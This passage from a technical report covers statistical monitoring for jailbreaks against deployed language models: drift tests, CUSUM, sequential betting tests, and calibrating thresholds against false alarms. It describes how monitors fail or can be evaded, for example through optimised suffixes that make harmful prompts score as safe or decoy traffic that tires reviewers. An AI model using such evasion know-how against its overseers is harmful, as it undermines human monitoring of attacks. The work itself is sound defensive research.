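If 5% of the reference data is attack queries, a window with 5% attack queries will match it, and a clean window will look abnormal. A sudden rise in alarms on apparently ordinary traffic is therefore a reason to inspect the reference set as well as the traffic.

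The 0.3% false alarm rate is probably optimistic for a live service. The harmless test queries were a random sample from the same datasets as the reference queries, so they had not drifted. In most combinations, the attack and normal queries also came from different datasets, such as Wikipedia text and film reviews, which makes them easier to tell apart.

MMD with a fixed kernel also gives no special weight to the few directions in which an attack might differ from normal use. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) proposes a test that learns which features of a model's hidden activations separate the incoming batch from an attack-free reference set. The motivation is that attackers who refine a jailbreak over many attempts can evade even the strongest defences that examine one prompt at a time. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3,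 the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. The learned features also give a reviewer a starting point for investigating a flagged batch. They separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and requests wrapped in an elaborate scaffold, which lay in nearly perpendicular directions. The same division appeared in harmless prompts, so it partly reflects how people write prompts, and a scaffold isn't proof of an attack.

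### Repeating a test every day

A daily test with a 1% false alarm rate produces an average of 3.65 false alarms a year, and the chance of a year without one is under 3%. If the operator tests ten layers separately, the average rises to 36.5. The operator can bring the average back to at most 3.65 by dividing the permitted rate by the number of layers, so that each test runs at 0.1%. This *Bonferroni correction* is stricter than necessary when the layers tend to raise false alarms on the same days.

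Even a very low false alarm rate adds up over many tests. The hypothetical bank from earlier sections receives 20,000 conversations a day. If each supplied one query, they would fill about 4,900 windows of 1,500 queries in a year, and a 0.3% false alarm rate would produce about 15 false alarms. To get only one false alarm in ten years from a daily test, the operator would have to set the rate at 0.027%. A thousand harmless comparisons are too few to find the threshold that gives this rate, and a test that strict would miss most small changes.

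For faster detection, an operator can test a sliding window after every request. Successive windows share most of their requests, so false alarms tend to cluster and the arithmetic for daily tests no longer applies. To account for this, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) runs the detector over 50 harmless streams, records the highest value in each, and sets the threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. The threshold applies only to streams of the same length, and a percentile estimated from 50 values is imprecise. False alarm rates for four safety classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% per stream.

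Leong's detector compares the distribution of a classifier's recent scores with that at the start of the stream. It raised an alarm at some point in all 800 simulated streams that switched abruptly from harmless prompts to a different collection, usually of harmful ones. In 87% of cases, the alarm came after the switch and the detector raised none on a matching harmless stream. With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 requests.

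The detector performed much worse when an attack had fooled the classifier whose scores it monitored. Leong tested it on 22 harmful prompts whose machine-optimised suffixes made one classifier rate them as safe. When the detector monitored that classifier's scores, it missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because successful attacks scored as low as harmless prompts. Operators should therefore also monitor embeddings or activations.

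### Control charts and sequential tests

A *control chart* tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its normal range. The simplest kind looks only at the latest value. A *CUSUM* chart, short for cumulative sum, also adds up small deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is today's drift score, in standard deviations above its normal mean, and k is an allowance that cancels ordinary fluctuations. The chart raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. An *EWMA* chart (exponentially weighted moving average) instead keeps a running average that gives older values progressively less weight.

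The table compares daily tests with CUSUM charts for independent, normally distributed scores, using k = 0.5. The last column assumes a lasting rise of one standard deviation. The CUSUM values are approximate.

| Method | Days between false alarms | Days to detect the rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily test at 1% | 100 | 11 |
| Daily test at 0.1% | 1,000 | 55 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 930 | 10 |
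| CUSUM, h = 6 | 2,600 | 12 |

Making the daily test ten times stricter multiplies the delay by five. With CUSUM, raising the threshold h by one makes false alarms almost three times as rare and adds only two days to the delay. CUSUM loses this advantage for large, sudden changes, which a daily test also detects within a few days.

CUSUM accumulates harmless drift as readily as harmful drift. If ordinary use shifts the average score by half a standard deviation, the chart with h = 5 raises an alarm after about 38 days instead of 930.

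In Leong's simulated streams where 12% of scores came from an attack, CUSUM took 88 requests to detect it, while the sliding window took 1,421 and caught only 55% of cases. CUSUM also detected attacks that made up 4% of scores, after about 930 requests. But when Leong replaced uniform harmless traffic with a mixture that included code and creative writing, CUSUM raised false alarms on every stream in one run of the experiment, and in another run its results barely changed. Leong did not find out why the runs differed. The sliding window's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on the mixture, and recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

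*Sequential tests* allow an operator to check after every request without accumulating false alarms. One version works like a series of bets against the claim that traffic is normal. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each score T:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λ(Tₜ − μ₀))

where μ₀ is the normal mean and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the score arrives. If the mean really is μ₀, the bets are fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then says that the probability of wealth ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

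This guarantee depends on knowing μ₀. With a permitted false alarm rate of 5%, Leong measured rates of at most 0.8% in simulations with the true mean and up to 4.5% when μ₀ was estimated from 500 harmless scores. Those streams were only 500 requests long, and over a longer period even a small error in μ₀ would keep adding to the wealth. The guarantee also applies only while normal use stays the same. When customers change their habits, the test correctly detects a change, but the operator gets an alarm about harmless drift. When both methods used the same reference scores, the betting test had an average delay of 35.7 requests, compared with 27.5 for the sliding window.

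### Persist-3

An operator may want to know whether attackers have found a new method, and a general drift test can't separate this from a change in the mix of familiar attacks. *Persist-3*, which Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, developed for this purpose, raises an alarm only when no single known attack method explains the recent prompts. It works as follows:

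1. Record the target model's activations for each prompt, before any reply goes out, and use PCA to reduce them to at most 32 directions.
2. For each known attack method, called a source, compute the prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance from that source's mean, using a covariance matrix with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage.
3. Turn each distance into a *conformal p-value*, which is approximately the share of that source's calibration prompts that lie at least as far out. With n calibration prompts, the formula is p = (1 + number at least as far out) / (n + 1).
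4. Take −log p for each source and average it over the last ten prompts.
5. Take the minimum of these averages across the sources, which measures the evidence against the best-fitting known attack.
6. Raise an alarm when this minimum stays at or above a threshold for three consecutive prompts.

If 4 of 99 calibration prompts lie at least as far out as the new one, p is 5/100 and −log p is 3.0. The p-values put all sources on the same scale, even if one source's prompts are much more spread out than another's. For prompts that come from a source, −log p averages about 1. The main experiment used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of about 0.08 against even the closest known attack.

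Requiring three crossings in a row removes many chance alarms, which lets the operator lower the threshold. In a test on shorter streams, this raised the detection rate from 0.376 to 0.466 but also increased the average delay from 7.5 to 8.9 prompts. An alarm depends on only the last twelve prompts, so a change from one known attack to another stops affecting the result after twelve prompts. Until then, a window with prompts from both attacks may fit neither and cause a false alarm.

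Qian and colleagues tested eleven attack methods on four models, treating each method in turn as unknown. The streams contained 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown method halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams. SR-DKW, which keeps a running total over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. The total grows when every known source fits poorly and shrinks when one fits well. Neither method raised an alarm in 1,835 streams that stayed with one known attack. When SR-DKW could use only the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so most of its advantage came from its longer memory. However, old evidence can keep influencing the total after the attacker has changed methods.

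With a threshold chosen on short streams, CUSUM raised a false alarm in 99% of longer streams that only switched between known attacks. After Qian and colleagues matched the stream lengths, it detected no unknown attacks.

New methods were hardest to detect when they resembled an old one. Across the eleven methods, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with how poorly the closest known source fit. Persist-3 is therefore most useful against attacks unlike the known ones, and existing safeguards are still needed for variants of familiar attacks.

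Qian and colleagues then added each method to two jailbreak detectors, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, in a replay of recorded attacks on Llama 2. After an alarm, the system escalated every later prompt in the stream. Alone, MTK caught 39.7% of the jailbreaks that had originally succeeded, and Prompt Guard 2 caught 30.4%. Adding Persist-3 raised these figures by 7.4 and 7.0 percentage points, respectively, and adding SR-DKW raised them by 10.0 and 9.6 points. Of every 100 extra prompts the methods escalated, between 5 and 8 were jailbreaks that had originally succeeded. Qian and colleagues assumed that escalation always prevents the harmful reply.

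All these streams contained only attack prompts, so familiar attacks caused every false alarm, and the results don't measure how often harmless users would trigger one. Harmless prompts probably also lie far from every known attack, and if so, a stream of them would set off Persist-3. An operator could add harmless use as another source, but a window that mixed harmless prompts with a known attack might still fit neither source. The operator could instead run Persist-3 only on prompts that a safety classifier has flagged, but then it would never see the attacks that the classifier missed. Qian and colleagues did not test either arrangement.

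### Telling input drift from a model change

New inputs, a new model, or both can cause a drift alarm or make replies worse. *Your Users Drift While Your Model Stands Still* (tianpan.co, 2026), a commentary on running language-model applications, points out that these causes produce the same symptoms but need different remedies. If the users have changed, replacing the model or complaining to its provider is wasted effort.

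The operator can separate the causes by replaying stored requests through the new model and recent requests through the old one. Suppose a service refused 2% of requests before an update and now refuses 6%. The table shows four possible results of the replay.

| Old requests, new model | Recent requests, old model | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% refused | 6% refused | The requests changed |
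| 6% refused | 2% refused | The model changed |
| 4% refused | 4% refused | Both changed, with separate effects |
| 2% refused | 2% refused | The new model refuses a new kind of request |

An operator who replayed only the old requests would miss the last case and conclude that the update was harmless, even though the old model would have answered the new requests.

The comparison needs a measure that means the same thing for both models, such as refusal rates, quality ratings or reply embeddings from a fixed encoder. The models' own activations are unsuitable because they depend on the weights. Replies also vary from one run to the next, so the operator should run each request several times on both models and could use MMD to compare the two collections of reply embeddings.

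Everything else has to stay fixed during the replay, including the system prompt, the sampling settings and any documents the service retrieves. An out-of-date document index can lower quality even when neither the users nor the model have changed. Replaying opening messages is safer than replaying whole conversations, because a user's later messages respond to what the old model wrote.

If the service uses a provider's API, the old model may no longer be available. The operator can prepare for this by choosing a few hundred varied requests, storing the replies, and rerunning the requests every day. A change in the replies suggests that the model or the software around it has changed, even if the provider has not announced an update.

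The two causes can also interact. tianpan.co describes users who get a bad answer and then write longer, more defensive prompts, so a model update can cause input drift some days later. Running the replay as soon as the model changes, before users adapt, makes the direct effect of the change easier to isolate.

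## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false alarms

An anomaly score only ranks inputs. To act on it, the operator has to choose a threshold, which determines how many harmless users the detector disturbs for each attack it catches.

### Taking the threshold from calibration scores

The threshold is a quantile of the calibration scores. For an FPR of 1% with 3,000 harmless inputs, the operator uses the 30th highest score. If the threshold is the k-th highest of n calibration scores, and new harmless inputs come from the same distribution, the expected FPR is

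k / (n + 1)

This is an average over possible calibration sets. A single set may contain too many or too few high-scoring inputs, so the true FPR can be well above or below the target. The table shows the range of true FPRs for a 1% target, leaving out the most extreme 5% of cases at each end.

| Calibration inputs | Scores at or above the threshold | True FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 2 | 0.2% to 2.3% |
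| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The precision depends mainly on k, the number of scores at or above the threshold, so strict targets need far more data. With 3,000 inputs, a target FPR of 0.1% leaves only three scores at or above the threshold, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.21%. With 200 inputs, the operator can't aim for less than about 0.5%, even by setting the threshold at the highest score. For the same reason, a detector that raises no false alarms on 500 harmless inputs could still have a true FPR as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

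Adding validation data doesn't help if it is unlike the text the detector will be used on. Azov and colleagues had more than 15,000 harmless inputs in their validation set and aimed to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs, but their detector for the Phi-3.5 model flagged 0.5% of those in the test text. That is at most five false alarms, so chance may explain part of the gap.

### Why most alarms are false

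Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a recall of 45% at an FPR of 1%. The detector catches 45 attacks and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only one alarm in 223 is real. If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take 335 hours to review, which is a full shift for 42 people and more than seven hours for each attack caught.

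If π is the share of requests that are attacks, r is the recall and f is the FPR, the share of alarms that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Half the alarms are real when f = πr / (1 − π). In this example that is 0.0045%, or about one false alarm per 22,000 harmless requests.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.45% | 335 hours |
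| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.3% | 35 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 31% | 5 hours |
| 0.0045% | 45 | 50% | 3 hours |

The table overstates the detector's performance at stricter thresholds because it keeps recall at 45%, while in practice a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. Improving recall instead of lowering the FPR would barely help. If the detector caught all 100 attacks at an FPR of 1%, 99% of its alarms would still be false.

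A threshold this strict is also hard to set. The operator needs about 220,000 harmless inputs to have ten calibration scores above it. A random sample of traffic that large would contain about 22 attacks, and about ten of them would also score above the intended threshold. Unless staff read the highest-scoring calibration inputs and remove the attacks, the threshold will be too high.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms would be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. The published results Axelsson found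 for anomaly detectors showed false alarm rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson also doubted that staff would keep responding to alarms. Research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. There were no such experiments on computer security staff, so 50% is a rough guide to what reviewers will tolerate.

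Another way to choose a threshold is to weight each kind of mistake by how serious it is. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for *probes*, small classifiers trained on labelled activations, which they used to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security.

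Harmless requests far outnumber attacks, so weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate still treats a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one missed attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms. An operator who thinks a miss is worse than that should accept a higher false positive rate.

### Thresholds that failed on real traffic

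Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether a threshold set on one kind of harmless prompt gives the same FPR on another. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), twelve families of jailbreak, and five detectors:

- MTK compares a prompt with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it counts how many harmful ones are closer than the prompt's nearest harmless neighbours, then measures how unusual the pattern across layers is.
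- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces, meaning the changes to the model's weights that training on it would cause, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's activations.
- A linear probe is trained on MTK's 1,600 reference prompts.
- Windowed perplexity uses only the text.

MTK is the closest of the four internal detectors to those in earlier sections, although it needs harmful examples.

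Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% FPR using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. With so few calibration prompts, chance alone could push the measured rate to about 9%, but MTK's rates were higher, at 11.6% on Llama 3, 23.6% on Llama 2, 25.2% on Vicuna and 27.2% on Mistral. On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the FPR exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 detector-model pairs.

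MTK and the linear probe had other Dolly prompts among their reference examples, so new Dolly prompts looked more normal than real users' prompts and the threshold was too low. This is only part of the explanation, because perplexity has no reference examples and its FPR was still above 12% on every model. Equally small samples from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower FPR, so the small number of calibration prompts was not the main cause.

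Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also cut MTK's average recall on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original recall had therefore come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts of all kinds. The table gives the range across the four models, with recall averaged over the twelve jailbreak families and thresholds set on ToxicChat.

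| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, threshold set for 5% on Dolly | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
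| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average recall of any internal detector, 41.6%. MTK had the highest AUROC on that model, 0.962, but its recall was only 17.4%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still have low recall at a given threshold when the attacks' scores lie close together. Suppose every prompt in a jailbreak family scores higher than exactly 93% of harmless prompts. The AUROC is 0.93, but a threshold with an FPR of 5% catches none of the jailbreaks, while one with an FPR of 8% catches them all. Results on Llama 2 were very similar for SAA, a jailbreak that adds a template and a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful request. MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 and caught 11.4% of the SAA prompts at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%.

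The SAA suffix seems to make harmful requests look more normal to MTK. When Tehabsim and colleagues applied SAA to 850 different requests, MTK caught 0.7% of them on Llama 3 with the suffix and 96.9% without it. Windowed perplexity caught every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four models, even at a 1% false positive rate, although its average AUROC across the families was below 0.6. A detector with poor average results can still be worth running if it catches attacks that other detectors miss.

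### Swapping the reference examples

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested how much MTK's results depend on its reference examples. They replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each time, they reset the threshold to give an FPR of 5%, and they averaged the results over three versions of the reference set.

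| Model | SAA recall, control | SAA recall, SAA examples added | Other families, control | Other families, SAA examples added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Adding examples of an attack usually closed the gap, but on two models it lowered recall on the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral, it did not improve detection of SAA and made detection of the other families much worse. An operator who updates a detector after an incident should therefore retest it on every known attack.

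The random choice of reference examples also affected the results. When Tehabsim and colleagues kept the test prompts fixed and drew new reference examples from the same sources, MTK's recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published configuration ranked first or second out of 50 by average AUROC on all four models, so its published results are close to its best. Operators can check their own detector for this sensitivity by refitting it on several random halves of the reference set. The effect may be smaller for a detector that uses only harmless examples, which this experiment did not test.

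The attackers in the study did not try to evade the detectors, so recall against a determined attacker would probably be lower. But the study also counts every jailbreak prompt as an attack, whether or not it worked, so a missed prompt did not necessarily lead to harm. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found only three that gave usable help.

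A detector's results can change considerably depending on whether they count all jailbreak attempts or only those that produced harmful output. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports a detector that, at a false positive rate of 1%, caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful output but 81.5% of all attempts.

The table isn't a fair ranking of the detectors, because three of the twelve families contained fewer than 50 prompts, and the HiddenDetect results and most of the GradSafe results come from adapted versions of those methods. The models are also small and old. Neither the gap between AUROC and recall at a low FPR nor the need to calibrate on real traffic depends on these limitations.

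### Who pays for false alarms

A large example came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with strict safety classifiers that sent flagged requests to a weaker model. These are trained classifiers rather than anomaly detectors, but a false alarm affects the user in the same way. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a journalist describes asking "What is protein?" and being switched to the weaker model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active.

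Users may not be able to tell what triggered a block. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger one. Anthropic also charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

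False alarms also fall mainly on particular groups. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of harmless security questions and 11.5% of harmless longer conversations about security. The last two figures are the relevant ones for a security professional. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that one set of deliberate restrictions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the restrictions would affect at least 30% of their requests.

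The users most at risk of false alarms from an anomaly detector are those whose language or work is rare in the reference set. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million daily requests are in Swahili, and the detector flags 98.4% of them, as one did in the test by Feng and colleagues. The overall FPR rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, so an operator watching only that number would not notice that the service had become useless in Swahili. Operators should measure the FPR separately for each language and main use, which takes several hundred calibration inputs for each.

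Collecting more reference examples is a better fix for uneven false-alarm rates across languages than setting a separate threshold for each language. Separate thresholds would even out the rates, but an attacker could then write in the language with the most permissive one.

False alarms also affect frequent users more. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 50 requests a day has about a 39% daily chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

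Attackers can also benefit from false alarms. Axelsson mentions old security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker could create the same conditions at an AI service by first sending hundreds of strange but harmless prompts.

### Rates that developers have published

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published some figures for classifiers and probes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for detecting requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from its Claude.ai service, or about 19 more refused conversations.

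Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a later, two-stage version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe scores every exchange, and a separate classifier checks those the probe flags. They ran it on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Per million queries, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals.

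| System | What the developer counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Added refusals, Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, probe | Live traffic sent to a second check | 5.5% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, whole system | Live queries it would have refused | 0.05% |
| Kramár and colleagues, probe | Ordinary coding prompts flagged in a test | 0.7% |
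| Anthropic, Fable 5 at launch | Sessions in which a safeguard triggered | under 5% |

The Fable 5 figure, from Anthropic's launch announcement, is far higher than 0.05%, but it counts sessions rather than requests and covers more topics. If a session contained 20 requests, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.25% of requests. The figures for live traffic also include real attacks, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly flagged. None of the five figures comes from an anomaly detector, and such low rates will probably be harder to reach with detectors that look for anything unusual than with classifiers that look for a few dangerous topics.

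Cunningham and colleagues had more success calibrating two other versions. They set the thresholds so that each version refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and on live traffic the versions refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Thresholds set on real conversations can apparently carry over to a different service, at least for classifiers with a narrow subject.

Some developers accept a high false positive rate on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers may unlock only requests in the margin. When researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more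 routine coding and debugging.

A margin like this can shrink later. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company then rewrote the rules defining dangerous content, retrained the classifier, and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. An anomaly detector has no such rules, so its operator has to add harmless examples to the reference set or change the score.

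### Matching the response to the false-positive rate

Few detectors are accurate enough to justify blocking every request they flag, but milder responses are workable even with far more false alarms. The rates below are judgments for a service with a million requests a day. The rates for a second check and for blocking are close to what Cunningham and colleagues measured.

| Response | Tolerable FPR | False alarms a day | Main cost |
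| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log the request | 5% | 50,000 | Storage and privacy |
| Run a second automatic check | 1% to 5% | 10,000 to 50,000 | Computation and a short delay |
| Answer with a weaker model | 0.1% | 1,000 | Worse answers |
| Block | 0.05% | 500 | Refused users |
| Send to a human reviewer | 0.01% | 100 | About three hours of staff time |

Human review needs a lower false-alarm rate than blocking because staff time is limited, even though a wrong block harms the user more than a wrong review does. A service could hire more reviewers to handle a higher rate, but most of the cases they read would still be false alarms.

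A second check makes the biggest difference. In the earlier example, the detector raised 45 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a second classifier examines only these, with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%. That leaves about 40 true alarms and 100 false ones, which reviewers could read in under five hours. But if the classifier tends to make the same mistakes as the detector, its FPR on these requests might be 10%, leaving 1,000 false alarms. The second check should therefore use different information from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better.

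The second check can't recover attacks that the detector never flagged, so the detector's threshold should be low. The second check also has to be able to clear requests, not just flag more of them. *CT0* (2026) describes a system in which a fast classifier sends uncertain cases to a slower one. The fast classifier alone caught 88.9% of harmful requests, with a false positive rate of 6.7%. Adding the slower one raised recall to 94.4%, but it also raised the false positive rate to 14.8%. The test had only 210 harmless requests, so false alarms rose from 14 to 31.

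Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. Their system passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the higher one, and sends the rest to a language model. With about 8% of requests going to the language model, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the uncertainty margins were wide.

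Operators can also wait for more evidence about a user, an approach that *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses for computer networks. Suppose the operator acts only when at least three of an account's 20 requests raise alarms. With a recall of 45% and an FPR of 1%, this rule would catch 99.9% of accounts that sent only attacks and affect 0.1% of harmless accounts. The 0.1% figure assumes that false alarms occur at random. Someone who writes in a language missing from the reference set may trigger an alarm with nearly every request, so waiting for three alarms would not protect them. Attackers could also spread their requests over many accounts.

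Users should be able to see any response to an alarm and object to it. Anthropic at first restricted some of Fable 5's help with AI development without telling the people affected. After complaints, it made the restrictions visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding responses also deprives the operator of information, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

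For the hypothetical bank, with 20,000 conversations a day, a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 200 false alarms daily. That number is suitable for logging and a second check. For human review, the bank might want 20 a day, but a threshold aimed at 0.1% and set using 3,000 calibration conversations could produce anywhere from 5 to 42 a day. A simpler rule is to have staff read the 20 highest-scoring conversations each day, which fixes the workload. An attack could drop out of the top 20 on a day with many strange but harmless conversations, so the bank should keep the full log and search it whenever reviewers discover a new attack.

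## How well the detectors catch jailbreaks and other manipulative inputs

Anomaly detection could help against jailbreaks because safety training uses a finite set of examples to teach a model to refuse. A successful jailbreak has to be something those examples did not cover. If it also differs from normal use, a detector can catch it without having seen that kind of attack before.

The last step of the argument is weak because a prompt can be unlike the examples in safety training and still resemble ordinary requests. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why jailbreaks work. In *mismatched generalisation*, the model learned to understand some kind of input, such as encoded text, that safety training barely covered. Such inputs are rare in most services, so the argument fits them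 well. In *competing objectives*, the prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, which can be done in fluent, ordinary English.

Ganguly and colleagues support the argument with an idea from information theory, the *typical set*. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, most of the 10,000 safe instructions they embedded in 1,024 dimensions lay in a thin shell around the mean, and few lay near the mean itself. An input can therefore be atypical by being either too close to the mean or too far from it.

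### Trust The Typical

The T3 detector describes each prompt by its neighbours, using four measures for each of three encoders. Each reference prompt has a "reach", which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.

- *Precision* is 1 if the new prompt lies within the reach of at least one reference prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* counts how many reference prompts have the new prompt within their reach, and rescales the count.
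- *Recall*, which here has a different meaning from the share of attacks caught, uses the new prompt's own reach, measured to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other prompts under test. It is the share of reference prompts within that reach.
- *Coverage* is 1 if at least one reference prompt is within that reach, and 0 otherwise.

A density model then learns which combinations of the twelve numbers are normal. This model is either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data. For most of the 18 benchmarks, the reference set was about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations.

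Ganguly and colleagues define their main error rate as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but their numbers instead fit the share of harmful prompts missed when it flags 5% of safe ones. For example, the OR-Bench test had 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones. The reported rate of 22.17% is 133 out of 600, and no whole number of prompts out of 1,500 gives that percentage. Research on image models commonly calculates the rate the second way.

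On this reading, the 2.0% reported for offensive posts is a miss rate, and the claimed 75% cut in wrongly refused prompts is a cut in missed harmful ones. T3 still does well on toxic and hateful text. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the support vector version caught between 81% and 98% of it on six collections, while the Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, caught between 48% and 89%. The Perspective API missed 51.7% of the offensive posts, so it did better there than the method the paper names as the best competing one, which had an error rate of 75.2%.

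Results on harmful requests are much weaker. The table compares the recall of the Gaussian-mixture version of T3 with that of PolyGuard, a trained safety classifier, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Recall here has its usual meaning, the share of harmful requests that the detector flags.

| Test set | T3 AUROC | T3 recall | PolyGuard AUROC | PolyGuard recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 84% | 0.867 | 33% |
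| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 46% | 0.790 | 28% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 41% | 0.850 | 22% |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 33% | 0.860 | 36% |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 22% | 0.807 | 27% |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 19% | 0.801 | 13% |

PolyGuard was at a disadvantage because it expects a prompt and a reply, and Ganguly and colleagues gave it the same canned refusal as the reply every time. Some of the test sets, including AdvBench, consist of plain harmful requests that other researchers turn into jailbreaks, so the table is weaker evidence about detecting actual jailbreaks than the test sets' names suggest.

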